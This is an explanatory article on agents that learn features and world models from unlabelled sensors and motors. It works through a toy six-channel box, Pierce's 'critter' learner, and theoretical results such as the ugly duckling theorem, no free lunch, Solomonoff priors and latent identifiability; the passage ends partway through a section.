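# AI agents that learn their own models without prescribed features or model families

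## What the agent is given and what it must choose for itself

Machine learning programs improve with data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. For most of them, an engineer still decides which data to collect, which quantities to compute from them, what kind of formula or network will make the predictions and how to score the result. The program then fits numbers within those choices. A smaller line of research tries to leave these decisions to agents, which are programs or robots that receive observations and choose actions. The agent starts with sensor readings or pixels that have no labels to identify what they measure. It has to work out what to extract from them, what form its predictions should take and when its model needs revising. In practice, people still make some of these decisions, and which ones they make varies by system.

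One reason to want such an agent is that it saves its designers work. *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors* (Pierce, 1995) argues that a robot that works out what its own sensors measure can cope when one of them fails, and that its designer need not write new code for every new set of hardware. Another reason is that the agent may face unfamiliar surroundings. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that the most important events in a physical system, such as rare faults, may never appear in a training set collected beforehand. In scientific work, people often do not know the right variables to begin with, and *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) singles out science as the domain where the governing mechanisms are only partly known. *The FM Agent* (2025) claims that the automated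 machine-learning system it describes finds predictive features that human analysts would not think of, but this claim comes from the system's own developers.

### A box with six numbers and two buttons

An agent could be given a sealed box with two buttons and six channels, each showing a number that updates once a second, all unlabelled. The agent doesn't know that the box contains a small cart on a straight track between two walls. Channels 1 and 2 measure the cart's distance from the left and right walls as fractions of the track's length, so they add up to 1 apart from noise. Channel 3 measures the light from a lamp at the right-hand end. Channel 4 is the battery voltage, which falls slowly. Channel 5 is broken and always reads 0.2. Channel 6 follows the temperature of the room outside, which neither button affects. The first button moves the cart a tenth of the track to the left and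 the second moves it a tenth to the right, unless the cart is already at the wall in that direction.

The box is a simplified version of the problem in Pierce's dissertation, where the learner received 29 numbers and sent two control signals. Twenty-four of the numbers came from distance sensors on a simulated robot (one was broken and stuck at 0.2), one came from the battery, and four came from a compass. The control signals drove the robot's two treads. The learner knew how many inputs and outputs there were, but not what they meant. Pierce compares the learner to a codebreaker with an enemy's message.

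In the box, a raw observation is the list of six readings at one moment, and the actions are pressing the first button, pressing the second, or waiting. A feature is a quantity the agent computes from raw observations and uses as input to a model. Pierce's formal definition is slightly wider and includes any function of time whose present value depends only on the sensor readings up to now. Examples are the value of channel 1, the drop in channel 4 over the last minute, and the average of channel 1 and (1 − channel 2), which tracks the cart's position, usually with less noise than either channel alone.

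A model is whatever the agent uses to predict what it will observe, including the effects of its own actions. Write x for the position feature, and let l and r equal 1 when the agent presses the first or the second button and 0 otherwise. One model of the box is

next x = x + 0.1 (r − l)

The 0.1 is a number that the agent can fit from data. The rest is the model structure: which quantities appear in the model and how they connect. Position depends on its own last value and on the buttons, and the battery and the room temperature play no part. The model family is the whole set of models that the learner could have ended up with, in this case all linear functions. That family has a defect that no fitting will cure. With the cart at the right wall, x is 1, and after a press of the second button the model predicts 1.1, while the cart has not moved. A learner whose family is all Python programs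 can reach

next x = min(1, max(0, x + 0.1 (r − l)))

which gets the walls right. A model need not be a formula at all. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) sorts the models that researchers build for language-based agents into free-form language, structured records and executable code. "The second button pushes something along until it hits an end" is a model of the box in free-form language, easy to produce and harder to check than the line of code above.

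In an agent's model, the state is the summary of past observations and actions that the model uses to make predictions. For a cart that stops immediately after each press, the current value of x is a sufficient summary for predicting position. If the cart kept moving after a press, one set of readings would not be enough to predict where it will be next. The state would have to include its speed, which is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the agent infers and never directly observes. Many authors instead use "state" to mean the complete condition of the world at a given moment, which no agent ever sees. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes the two. There, the agent's summary is zₜ = φ(hₜ), where hₜ is the history of all observations and actions up to time t, and φ is a function that the agent learns. The summary zₜ need not correspond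 one to one with the true condition of the world.

### What people mean by a "world model"

Researchers often call a predictive model of this kind a world model, but the term now has several other meanings. They usually trace the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. *World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no accepted definition, although one field, reinforcement learning, uses the term fairly exactly. In that field, where agents learn from rewards, a world model is normally a learned rule for how the situation changes, combined with a predictor of reward, so that the agent can plan by imagining outcomes. Chu and colleagues report that in computer vision the term often means a generator of video or three-dimensional scenes. Among people who build language agents, it can mean a simulation written in text.

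*Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds such systems, classifies world models by their output. A renderer produces pixels for human eyes, a simulator produces the geometry and physics of a scene, and a planner produces actions. The Shanghai team object that this classification leaves open what the internal model is and how to build it. Oh's *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) instead distinguishes explicit models, which an agent can run forward step by step, from implicit ones, in which a network contains predictive regularities but has no separate part that can be run.

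The choice of meaning matters for the box. Suppose a learner sees a long recording of the six channels but no record of the button presses. It can learn to predict well how the readings tend to move under whoever was pressing the buttons. A video generator trained on films is in much the same position. Zhu notes that such predictors average over the actions in their data, which limits their use for planning. An agent using the box needs a stricter kind of model, one that predicts the next observation given the history and a particular action, which Zhu writes as p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).

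### Seven choices

In ordinary practice, people would settle most questions about the box before learning began. An engineer would read the manual, label channel 1 "distance from left wall", drop the broken channel, choose linear regression, pick squared error as the score, record an afternoon of button presses, and stop fitting once the error on some held-back recordings stopped falling. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), another survey, describes traditional work similarly, with people choosing algorithms by hand, tuning them and evaluating them on fixed datasets. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) liken such work to an assembly line in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*.

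If the agent gets the box untouched, it has to make each of these decisions itself, unless someone has already made it without saying so. This section distinguishes seven of them.

| Choice | What someone has to settle | In the box |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the sensors | Which channels measure related things, and which are useless | Channels 1 and 2 mirror each other; channel 5 never changes |
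| Meaning of the actions | What each control does, and under what circumstances | The buttons have opposite effects, except at the walls |
| Features | Which quantities to compute from the raw readings | The average of channel 1 and (1 − channel 2) |
| Model family | Which models the learner can end up with | Linear functions, or programs with conditions in them |
| Learning objective | What makes one model better than another | Error on all six channels, or only on those that the buttons affect |
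| Experience to collect | Which situations to visit, and how often | Random presses, or deliberate trips to the walls |
| Time of revision | When to refit, when to rebuild and when to stop | After a worn wheel shortens the cart's step |

The learning objective, which is easy to overlook, partly determines the model the agent learns. If the agent minimises its error on all six channels equally, the room temperature counts as much as the cart's position, and a learner with limited capacity may use much of it to predict the temperature. The agent may later need to revise only a value in the model, such as the 0.1 when a worn wheel halves the cart's step, or the model's structure, as when the track tilts and the cart rolls back by itself. Chu and colleagues reserve the highest of their three levels of world modelling, the "Evolver", for a system that revises the model itself when its predictions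 keep failing and replanning within the existing structure does not help.

Some of these choices have been automated more than others. *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) explains that older automated machine learning searches a space of designs that people have laid out, while newer agents built on language models write and rewrite whole programs. On MLE-Bench, a collection of 75 contests from the competition site Kaggle, the top agent's mean percentile rank rose from 45.2% to 83.1% in one year, according to Lin and colleagues. In *MLExpert* (2026), the agent builds the entire pipeline, from data processing and features to predictions, and decides when to revise it, but it is given the score and a written description of the task. The learner in front of the box has no such description. In *DataMaster* (2026), the agent finds the data and constructs the features, but people set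 the learning algorithm. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) notes that until then agents had edited models and training code but had largely not worked on the data. An agent said to have "built the model" may therefore have done different parts of the work in each of these systems.

### Targets, predictions and rewards

Much of this progress took place on tasks with plenty of labelled examples, and labels are a human contribution too. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer. For the box, somebody would have to label thousands of snapshots as "cart at the left wall" or "cart in the middle", and the learner would fit a function from readings to labels. In unsupervised learning, the learner has no labels and looks for regularities in the readings themselves, such as channels 1 and 2 adding up to 1. Self-supervised learning takes its right answers from the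 data. The program hides some of the readings, for instance the next ones, and the learner predicts them from the rest. The last two terms overlap, and Graves and Clancy (2019), in *Unsupervised learning*, count predicting one part of the data from another as unsupervised.

Self-supervision removes the need for human-written labels, but it does not by itself let the agent choose what to hide or how to score the guess. Designers usually still make those choices, so the checklist item for the learning objective remains theirs in those cases.

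Reward is a number that measures how well an agent is doing. For example, someone might wire a bell to the box so that it rings when the cart reaches the lamp. The bell gives the agent an outcome to seek but little information about how the box works. This is why Oh treats learning how the world behaves as separable from deciding what to do in it. An agent with a good model of the cart can go to the lamp today and to the opposite wall tomorrow without relearning how the cart behaves. Graves and Clancy group rewards with labels as signals that a human has to design, but a reward can also come from inside the agent. *Plan2Explore* (Rybkin, Hafner and Pathak, 2020) describes agents that explore using their own objective, independent of any particular task. Reward can therefore affect more than one item on the checklist. It can influence which experience the agent collects, and it can shape the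 learning objective if the agent models only what is relevant to the bell.

### Two readings of "without prescription"

An agent that learns "without prescribed features or model families" might start with no earlier experience, no data from people and no hints about its sensors or buttons. The phrase can also describe an agent that arrives with abilities it acquired earlier, as long as nobody has prescribed the features and the model for its current surroundings. Such an agent chooses both at run time, when its designers have finished and it is acting in those surroundings.

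An agent built on a large language model, a network trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text, could press the box's buttons, store the readings and write Python to plot them. It could notice that two channels mirror each other, try a linear model, find that it fails at the wall and add a condition. If nobody told it to do these things, it chose them at run time. Some of the credit may belong to the harness, the software, usually written by people, that gives the language model memory, tools and prompts. The agent had also learned from text before it touched a button, and that text, as Zhu observes, contains extensive descriptions of events, actions and their consequences. When the agent guesses that a slowly falling number is a battery level, it is drawing on what people have written about batteries.

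Lin and colleagues tested run-time choice on a harder problem, in which agents received a few labelled images per category and a much larger unlabelled set, and wrote programs to learn from both. In 8 of 12 settings, the best program an agent found beat the strongest human-designed method, in one case by 21.8 percentage points, on medical images of the retina. That count overstates the agents' success because it uses the best program in hindsight, judged by its score on the test data. Selecting the program by the agents' own feedback score instead lowered performance by as much as 47%. The agents chose their own methods, but mostly by recombining techniques from decades of published research. The researchers also fixed which two pretrained image networks the agents could use and supplied a simple program to start from.

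Pierce's learner came much closer to starting from nothing, with no human data and no description of its robot. Pierce lists what it did have: measures of whether two sensors behave alike, linear regression, a standard technique for finding the few directions in which data vary most, templates for controllers, the knowledge that readings run from 0 to 1, and rules for choosing motor commands, initially at random. These tools and assumptions all shape what the learner can find, even though none of them is about walls or treads. Pierce likens them to the predispositions an animal inherits.

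How much the difference matters depends on what the agent is for. Run-time choice can be enough for an engineer who is tired of building pipelines by hand. Someone who wants to know how much structure lies in bare sensor readings, which was one of Pierce's questions, learns little from a system trained on text about batteries. The importance of the difference is less clear for an agent in unfamiliar surroundings, because its earlier abilities help to the extent that the new surroundings resemble the old ones, and that is hard to establish in advance. No agent can learn from nothing, because every learner provably needs some assumptions.

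## Why every learner needs some assumptions

Every learner needs some starting assumptions, such as the short list of general tools and preferences that Pierce's learner began with. An inductive bias is any assumption that makes a learner prefer one model to another that fits the data equally well. Several mathematical results show that a learner with no such bias has no grounds for choosing features, predicting anything new, or deciding which hidden quantities underlie its readings. The open questions are how weak the assumptions can be and who supplies them.

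### Counting features

We can compare four moments in the box's history. At moment A, the cart is at the left wall and the room is warm. At B, the cart is a tenth of the track from the left wall and the room is cold. At C, the cart is at the right wall and the room is cold. At D, the cart is in the middle and the room is warm. If we compare positions, A and B are the most alike. But A and C are the two moments when the cart touches a wall, and A and D are the two when the room is warm.

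Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that we can't say which two things in a group are most alike unless some features count for more than others. Each yes-or-no feature picks out the class of things that have it, so counting features amounts to counting classes. A group of n things has 2ⁿ classes, because each thing can be in a class or out of it. Any two of the things are together in 2ⁿ⁻² of those classes, because each of the other n − 2 things can still be in or out. That number is the same for every pair, so every pair shares the same number of features.

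There are 16 possible classes of the four moments. A and B are both in four of them: {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. A and C are also both in four: {A, C}, {A, B, C}, {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, D}. For any pair, four classes contain both moments and four contain neither, so any two moments agree on exactly half of all possible features. This result is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by this count, a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

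Which of these classes look contrived depends on the agent's starting vocabulary. Even if an agent sticks to features that look natural, whoever chose its sensors has already favoured some features over others. For example, channel 1 measures distance from the left wall, so "near the left wall" takes one comparison and "at a wall" takes two. If the sensor measured distance to the nearest wall instead, "at a wall" would take one comparison, and the agent couldn't express "near the left wall" without further sensors.

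An agent can also favour features because they help it predict. Walls affect whether a button press will move the cart, so the agent has a reason to single out "at a wall". The theorem allows this because it applies only when all features count equally. But it does imply that the agent needs some basis for its preference, and a preference based on past usefulness assumes that the same features will stay useful.

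### Predicting what the agent has not seen

The 16 classes are also the 16 possible sets of answers to a yes-or-no question about the four moments. Suppose the question is whether pressing the first button would move the cart. The agent knows the answer at A, B and C and has to guess it at D. Exactly two of the 16 sets fit what it has seen, and they differ at D. If all 16 sets are equally likely, any guess has a 50% chance of being right, whatever rule the agent uses to make it.

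The no-free-lunch theorem for learning is the general version of this. Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner averages 50% accuracy on examples outside its training data, taken over all binary classification problems (*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, 2023). People have often taken this to mean that general-purpose learning is impossible and that each domain needs its own method.

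The usual reply disputes the assumption that all worlds are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that a uniform distribution over all possible worlds makes past data worthless as evidence by construction. Even after a thousand years of blue skies, it would make a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. Almost all of the worlds it covers are noise, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be compressed by more than ten bits. The 2023 paper argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks favour that kind of structure.

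This reply counters the claim that learning is hopeless, but a learner still needs assumptions. "The world is regular" is itself an assumption, and someone has to define "regular". For a robot, it may mean smoothness, so that small movements cause small changes in the sensor readings. The more ambitious proposal is to assume only that some program generates the observations, and that shorter programs are more likely than longer ones.

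### A prior over all programs

Ray Solomonoff made that proposal in 1964. It relies on a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can imitate any other once a suitable prefix, in effect an interpreter, precedes the program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give the version for an agent that acts. Write a for its actions so far, e for what it has observed, and |p| for the length of a program p in bits. Then

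ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p for which U(p, a) begins with e

ξ is the probability that U would output the agent's observations if each bit of its program were chosen by a coin toss. To predict, the agent compares ξ for the different ways the observations could continue.

Each additional bit halves a program's weight. One program for the box applies the rule from the last section, with the walls. A rival applies the same rule until next Tuesday and then swaps the two buttons. Every reading so far fits both, but if the extra instructions take 20 bits, the rival has about a millionth of the weight. The prior therefore breaks exactly the kind of tie that defeats an unbiased learner, and its model family leaves out no computable world. (Description length, which several later systems use as a working criterion, is a practical relative of the same idea.)

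The weights depend on the choice of U, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The standard defence is the invariance theorem. If q is the prefix that makes U imitate another machine T, then

ξ_U(e | a) ≥ 2^(−|q|) · ξ_T(e | a)

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) derives the constant 2^(−|q|), which does not depend on the amount of data. This is reassuring for pure prediction. Leike and Hutter recall that the number of wrong predictions on any computable sequence of zeros and ones is at most a multiple of its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Switching machines changes that length by at most a constant. But the constant can be enormous, and a guarantee of at most ten thousand errors is useless for an agent that runs for only a thousand steps.

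The prior is also incomputable, because evaluating the sum exactly would require knowing which programs ever print the agent's observations, and no procedure can determine that for every program. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) infers that no scientist or AI system could use it. Defenders answer that the priors of different machines converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. But the convergence result is about the exact priors and may not hold for the approximations. The paper concludes that Solomonoff's method does not provide a universal starting point for science or artificial intelligence. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) contrasts the method with the established view among Bayesians that data justify a conclusion only relative to the reasoner's starting prior.

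### How a bad reference machine ruins an agent

The dependence on U is much more serious once the learner acts. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that predicts with the universal prior and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem.

Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". Pick any computable way of behaving, such as never pressing a button. Construct an imaginary environment ν that matches the ordinary universal mixture ξ as long as the agent behaves that way, and that pays zero reward forever after the first departure. Now build a new mixture,

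ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. This still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as a universal prior. While the agent leaves the buttons alone, ν and ξ predict exactly the same observations, and no evidence can shift the balance between them. The agent's belief in ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), which is about 99% for ε = 0.01. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, pressing a button can be worth at most ε/(1 + ε) in expectation. So as long as waiting promises more than 0.01, the agent waits, and it never discovers that the cart moves.

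A second construction, for agents with a fixed lifetime, uses a machine that makes the agent's observations independent of its actions throughout that lifetime, so all behaviour looks equally good. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, because it has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime. One could require a natural machine, but there is no agreed definition of one. Requiring the machine to have a short description doesn't solve the problem, because the description's length depends on the language chosen.

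Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. About one draw in a hundred would lead the dogmatic agent to try a button. This remedy assumes that trying things out does no permanent harm.

### Learning from sequences that the learner's partner invents

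In the preprint *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested how much a learner can gain from a computable prior related to the universal prior, without any data from the world. They trained two small neural networks together, both starting from random values. One network, the generator, wrote short programs for a minimal universal machine. The machine ran them, and the other network, the learner, tried to predict each byte of their output from the bytes before it.

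Much depends on how the generator earns its reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output is hard to predict, but random bytes are as hard as anything and teach nothing. They settled on

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ_half − θ_now)⟩|

Here L(y) is the learner's prediction error on the output y, and ∇L(y) gives the direction in parameter space in which that error changes fastest. The term θ_half − θ_now measures how the learner's parameters have changed since the halfway point of the run so far, and P is a scaling taken from the training algorithm. Output that the learner has mastered produces almost no gradient, and noise produces a gradient that is mostly unrelated to the learner's recent progress. The reward is high for programs that extend what the learner has recently been learning.

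The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, music, speech, computer code and DNA, with no further training. Its error fell as a power law in the amount of computation used for self-play. In a small-scale comparison with one-million-parameter networks, the learner needed 5.34 bits per byte of English text, while a learner trained on randomly drawn programs needed 7.75 and blind guessing needs 8. On melodies, the self-play learner needed 2.20 bits per byte and the random-program learner needed 7.09. By round 512 of training, the generator was writing programs for Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, none of which the researchers found among 164 million randomly drawn programs. Access to every program is therefore of little use by itself, and most of the benefit came from learning which programs to generate.

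These results also bear on the reply to the no-free-lunch theorem. If melodies, photographs and English had nothing in common with each other or with short programs, a learner trained only on program output would not have improved on all of them. For comparison, Cowsik and colleagues trained networks on sequences from random grammars, whose structure resembles that of language. These did better on text and code and worse on images, music and speech, as one would expect from a narrower assumption.

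Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, a news report based on a university release, quotes Yoav Levine, who supervised the study, as saying that it disproved the assumption that a model must first train on huge amounts of real-world data to learn anything useful. The results support this for general predictive skill in small networks, but the learning still relied on the researchers' assumptions. They chose the machine and added ten shorthand instructions because these seemed to make self-play more efficient. They kept pulling the generator back towards short programs. They picked the reward after trying several, and tuned settings such as the learning rate by checking the error on real text and human DNA, which they acknowledge as a limited leak of information from real data.

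The method therefore moves the assumptions from the training data to the machine, the reward and the tuning. This change still matters because the new assumptions are far less specific to any one subject. Cowsik and colleagues also stress that facts about a particular world have to come from that world. A learner trained this way might quickly notice that two of the box's channels mirror each other, but it would have to press the buttons to find out what they do. The largest networks had under 25 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the trend continues at larger scales.

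### When good predictions leave the features undecided

An agent might predict its readings perfectly without having found the quantities that produce them. Researchers call these quantities, or latent variables, identifiable if enough data would determine them except for harmless differences in labelling, such as their order or sign.

Suppose two things vary inside the box: the cart's position, z₁, and the brightness of the lamp, z₂. Rescale both so that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let them be independent. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

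u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Each new variable is a sum of Gaussians, so it is also Gaussian, with variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and since they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. The pair (u₁, u₂) therefore has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂).

If the readings are x = g(z₁, z₂), a second model can start from the rotated coordinates u₁ and u₂, rotate them back and apply g. Both models produce the same readings with the same frequencies. In the first, the world consists of a position and a brightness, and in the second it consists of "position plus brightness" and "position minus brightness". A learner that ignores the order of the readings can't tell which pair of axes is real, however many readings it has.

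Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the same problem arises with distributions other than bell curves. For any two or more independent latents with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix all of them together and leave their joint distribution unchanged. One way to construct such a transformation is to stretch each variable's scale unevenly until the variable follows a bell curve, rotate the variables together, and then reverse the stretching. Learning the true factors without labels therefore requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The researchers add that the task may still be possible in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable assumption can exploit.

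They then checked whether existing methods had such assumptions built in. Each of the six methods they tested trains a network to compress an image into ten numbers and reconstruct it, with a penalty that encourages separate factors. They ran every method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random starting points per strength, on each of seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. They graded the resulting 12,600 networks with six scores for how well the learned numbers matched the true factors.

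The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point. A run with a poor setting and a lucky start often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky start. No measure available without labels, such as reconstruction error, reliably identified the good networks. Settings chosen because they worked well on one set of images did little better than random settings on another, matching or beating a random choice in 59.3% of trials. The images were toy-like and all the networks shared one architecture, so other methods might do better. Selection is the most troubling problem for an agent working alone, because some runs do separate the factors but the agent cannot reliably tell which ones without labels.

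### What the order of events adds

The impossibility theorem treats observations as unordered, but an agent receives them one after another, which helps. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a method that trains an encoder, a network that turns each observation into a short list of numbers. Training makes the lists for neighbouring moments as similar as possible, while keeping the lists as a whole in a Gaussian distribution that spreads equally in every direction. Without the second requirement, the encoder could give every observation the same list.

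They assume a world whose latents drift according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.9, a linear function of the latents has a correlation of 0.9 between one moment and the next. A purely quadratic one has a correlation of 0.81, and a cubic one 0.729. Any bending of the latents makes neighbouring moments less alike, so the best encoder is linear, and the Gaussian requirement forces it to be a rotation or reflection of the true latents. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among worlds with independent latents, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee a linear result.

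The proof covers encoders that output exactly as many numbers as the world has latents, but an agent facing an unfamiliar box would not know that number in advance. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that practical systems output far more numbers, and that distances between the learned lists have physical meaning only if the data cover the possible states broadly. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) uses past and future observations differently and recovers the latents as an unsorted block. It identifies the task-relevant part more precisely, up to an affine map, but this requires an extra training objective, and the method starts from the outputs of a fixed, pretrained vision network.

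Time removes the bending, but the 45-degree mixture remains because every latent in this world changes at the same rate. Whether the mixture matters depends on how the latents are used. Klindt and colleagues prove that an agent planning with rotated latents finds the same plans at the same cost, provided that rotation does not change the costs, as with straight-line distance to a goal. The mixture does matter in an example from *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026), in which a household robot has to slide a cup to the left and keep a nearby knife still. If one of the robot's learned variables mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife.

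### What sensors, surroundings and actions add

Zheng and colleagues remove the remaining rotation by choosing the one with the fewest links between latents and sensors. In the box, position affects channels 1, 2 and 3, and the lamp's brightness affects only channel 3, which makes four links. After the 45-degree rotation, both mixed variables affect all three channels, which makes six. Choosing the fewest links recovers the true latents, up to order and sign, if no two of them affect exactly the same set of sensors and their effects do not cancel by coincidence. The method needs no labels and works on an already trained encoder, but it assumes that the world's real variables are the ones with the sparsest effects.

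A learner can also use data from several environments. Suppose the lamp flickers more strongly on some afternoons, so that its variance is 4 while the cart's stays at 1. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ is then (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. The mixed variables, which looked independent before, are now correlated, so a learner that requires independence in every environment can reject them. This learner has to assume that the true latents stay independent in all the environments and that the readings depend on them in the same way each time. It also needs to know which data came from which environment.

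An agent can create such differences itself. Pressing a button moves the cart but not the lamp, so it changes one of the true latents but both of the mixed ones. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves that an agent can recover each of d latents separately, up to their order and a rescaling of each, if 2d + 1 of its actions change the latents' behaviour in sufficiently different ways. The proof also requires that the observations lose no information about the latents and that each latent has its own independent source of noise.

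This condition is demanding. For two latents it requires five suitable actions, and the box offers only three, counting waiting. In the Gaussian version that Liu and colleagues use in practice, the actions must also change how noisy each latent's next value is. The buttons move the cart a tenth of the track in either direction with the same noise, so half of the required variation is zero. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so such an agent might still learn the box, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

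An agent that has the right actions may still fail to learn its world if it rarely uses them. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) study worlds of the form z′ = Az + Ba + noise, where z is the latent state, a is the action, and A and B describe their effects on the next state. They find two conditions for a learner to recover A, B and the latents, the latter up to a rotation. Both conditions depend on how the agent behaved while collecting its data.

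One assumption concerns how predictable the latents are. The smallest eigenvalue of R, the covariance of the predictable part of the next state, must exceed the square of the largest. Eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5 fail this condition, since 0.9² is 0.81. The square of the more predictable latent can then be easier to predict than the other latent, so an encoder with room for only two features may learn the square instead.

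The other condition is that the agent's actions vary even when the state is the same. If it always presses the second button in the left half of the track and the first button in the right half, it cannot tell from the data whether the button or the position causes the movement. A model in which the cart drifts towards the middle by itself would fit just as well. Zhang and colleagues show that weak variation is nearly as bad as none, because the error in predicting the results of untried actions can grow in inverse proportion to the variation in the least-tried direction, while the error on the training data stays small. AIXI has a similar weakness, since it learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but not, in general, of those it never takes.

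## Starting from unlabelled sensors and motors

The identifiability results concern what an agent could recover from suitable data. Long before most of those results, a few researchers built agents that tried to do this with ordinary statistics in small simulated worlds. One of the most thorough attempts is the learner in Pierce's dissertation, which Benjamin Kuipers supervised. Pierce calls the learner a "critter" and distinguishes it from the robot, the machine the critter has to learn to use.

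The robot is a point in a simulated room of 6 by 4 metres, with some inner walls and obstacles. Its distance sensors form a ring and have a range of one metre. The robot starts by picking a random motor command, holding it for one second (ten time steps) and then picking another. Pierce found that this covers more of the robot's possible situations than picking a new command at every step.

### Grouping the sensors and finding their layout

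The critter's first job is to find out which of its 29 inputs belong together. Pierce's method relies on the fact that neighbouring sensors in a well-built array usually read nearly the same value, and that over time they spread their readings over the same range. This gives two measures of how different sensors i and j are:

d₁(i, j) = average over time of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

d₂(i, j) = ½ Σ |share of time i spends in an interval − share of time j spends in it|

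The sum runs over the intervals into which the critter divides the range of readings. d₂ is 0 if two sensors have identical histograms and 1 if their histograms do not overlap.

On each measure, every sensor has its own limit, set at twice the distance to its nearest neighbour. Two sensors count as similar if the distance between them is within both sensors' limits on both measures. The critter then groups sensors by chains of similarity, so if A is similar to B and B to C, all three go into one group. Chains are necessary because sensors on opposite sides of the ring face different walls and may have little in common.

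After 2,500 steps, the method had grouped the 23 working distance sensors together. It left the broken sensor, the battery and each of the four compass outputs on their own, though a person would have grouped the compass outputs together.

To recover the layout, the critter looks for sensor positions whose distances from one another match d₁. An exact match for 23 sensors can require 22 dimensions. The critter ranks the dimensions by how much of the variation each accounts for and keeps those before the largest drop, which in this case are the first two. It then adjusts the points, as if springs joined them, until their distances match d₁ as closely as two dimensions allow. The result was a ring with a gap where the broken sensor sits. Pierce repeated the procedure with a "roving eye", a simulated camera that moves over a photograph of the Oregon coast and has a 5 by 5 array of light sensors.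 The critter put all 25 sensors in one group and arranged them in two dimensions as a rough grid.

### The same step on the six-channel box

The box from the first section is small enough to work through by hand, with correlations in place of Pierce's two measures. In this simplified version, the agent presses the buttons at random until the cart has spent equal time at each of 11 positions from 0 to 1. The light reading is the square of the cart's position, there is no noise, and the room temperature and the battery vary independently of everything else.

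| | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Channel 5 | Channel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | −1.00 | 0.96 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Channel 2 | | −0.96 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Channel 3 | | | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Channel 4 | | | | undefined | 0 |
| Channel 5 | | | | | undefined |

Channel 5 has no correlation with any other channel because it never varies. If the agent joins channels whose correlation is above 0.9 or below -0.9, it gets the group {1, 2, 3} and three channels on their own. To order the channels within the group, the agent can define the distance between two channels as 1 minus their correlation. Channel 3 is then 0.04 from channel 1 and 1.96 from channel 2, and channels 1 and 2 are 2.00 apart. These distances fit on a line in the order 1, 3, 2. The agent has recovered an order based on similarity, which may differ from the order in which the sensors were mounted.

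Pierce's actual rule would do worse here. Channels 1 and 2 differ by 0.55 on average. Channel 1's nearest neighbour is channel 3, at 0.15, so its limit is 0.30 and the rule keeps channels 1 and 2 apart. The rule also separates channels 1 and 3, because their histograms differ too much. Channel 2's histogram matches channel 1's almost perfectly, so the limit on this measure is close to zero, and channel 3, the light sensor, spends far more of its time near 0 than channel 1 does. Channel 1 therefore ends up alone. In the robot's ring, a chain of intermediate sensors links those that face opposite ways, but the box has none. Pierce similarly warns that a robot with only four distance sensors may have too few for the grouping to work.

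### One control signal for each way of moving

Once the sensors have positions, the critter can detect motion, because a pattern of readings that shifts from one sensor to the next has a direction and a speed. It uses this motion to work out what its motors do. It tries 32 motor commands, spread evenly over the possible combinations of the two treads, for 20 minutes in total. For each command, it averages the motion at each of the 23 sensors, which gives 46 numbers.

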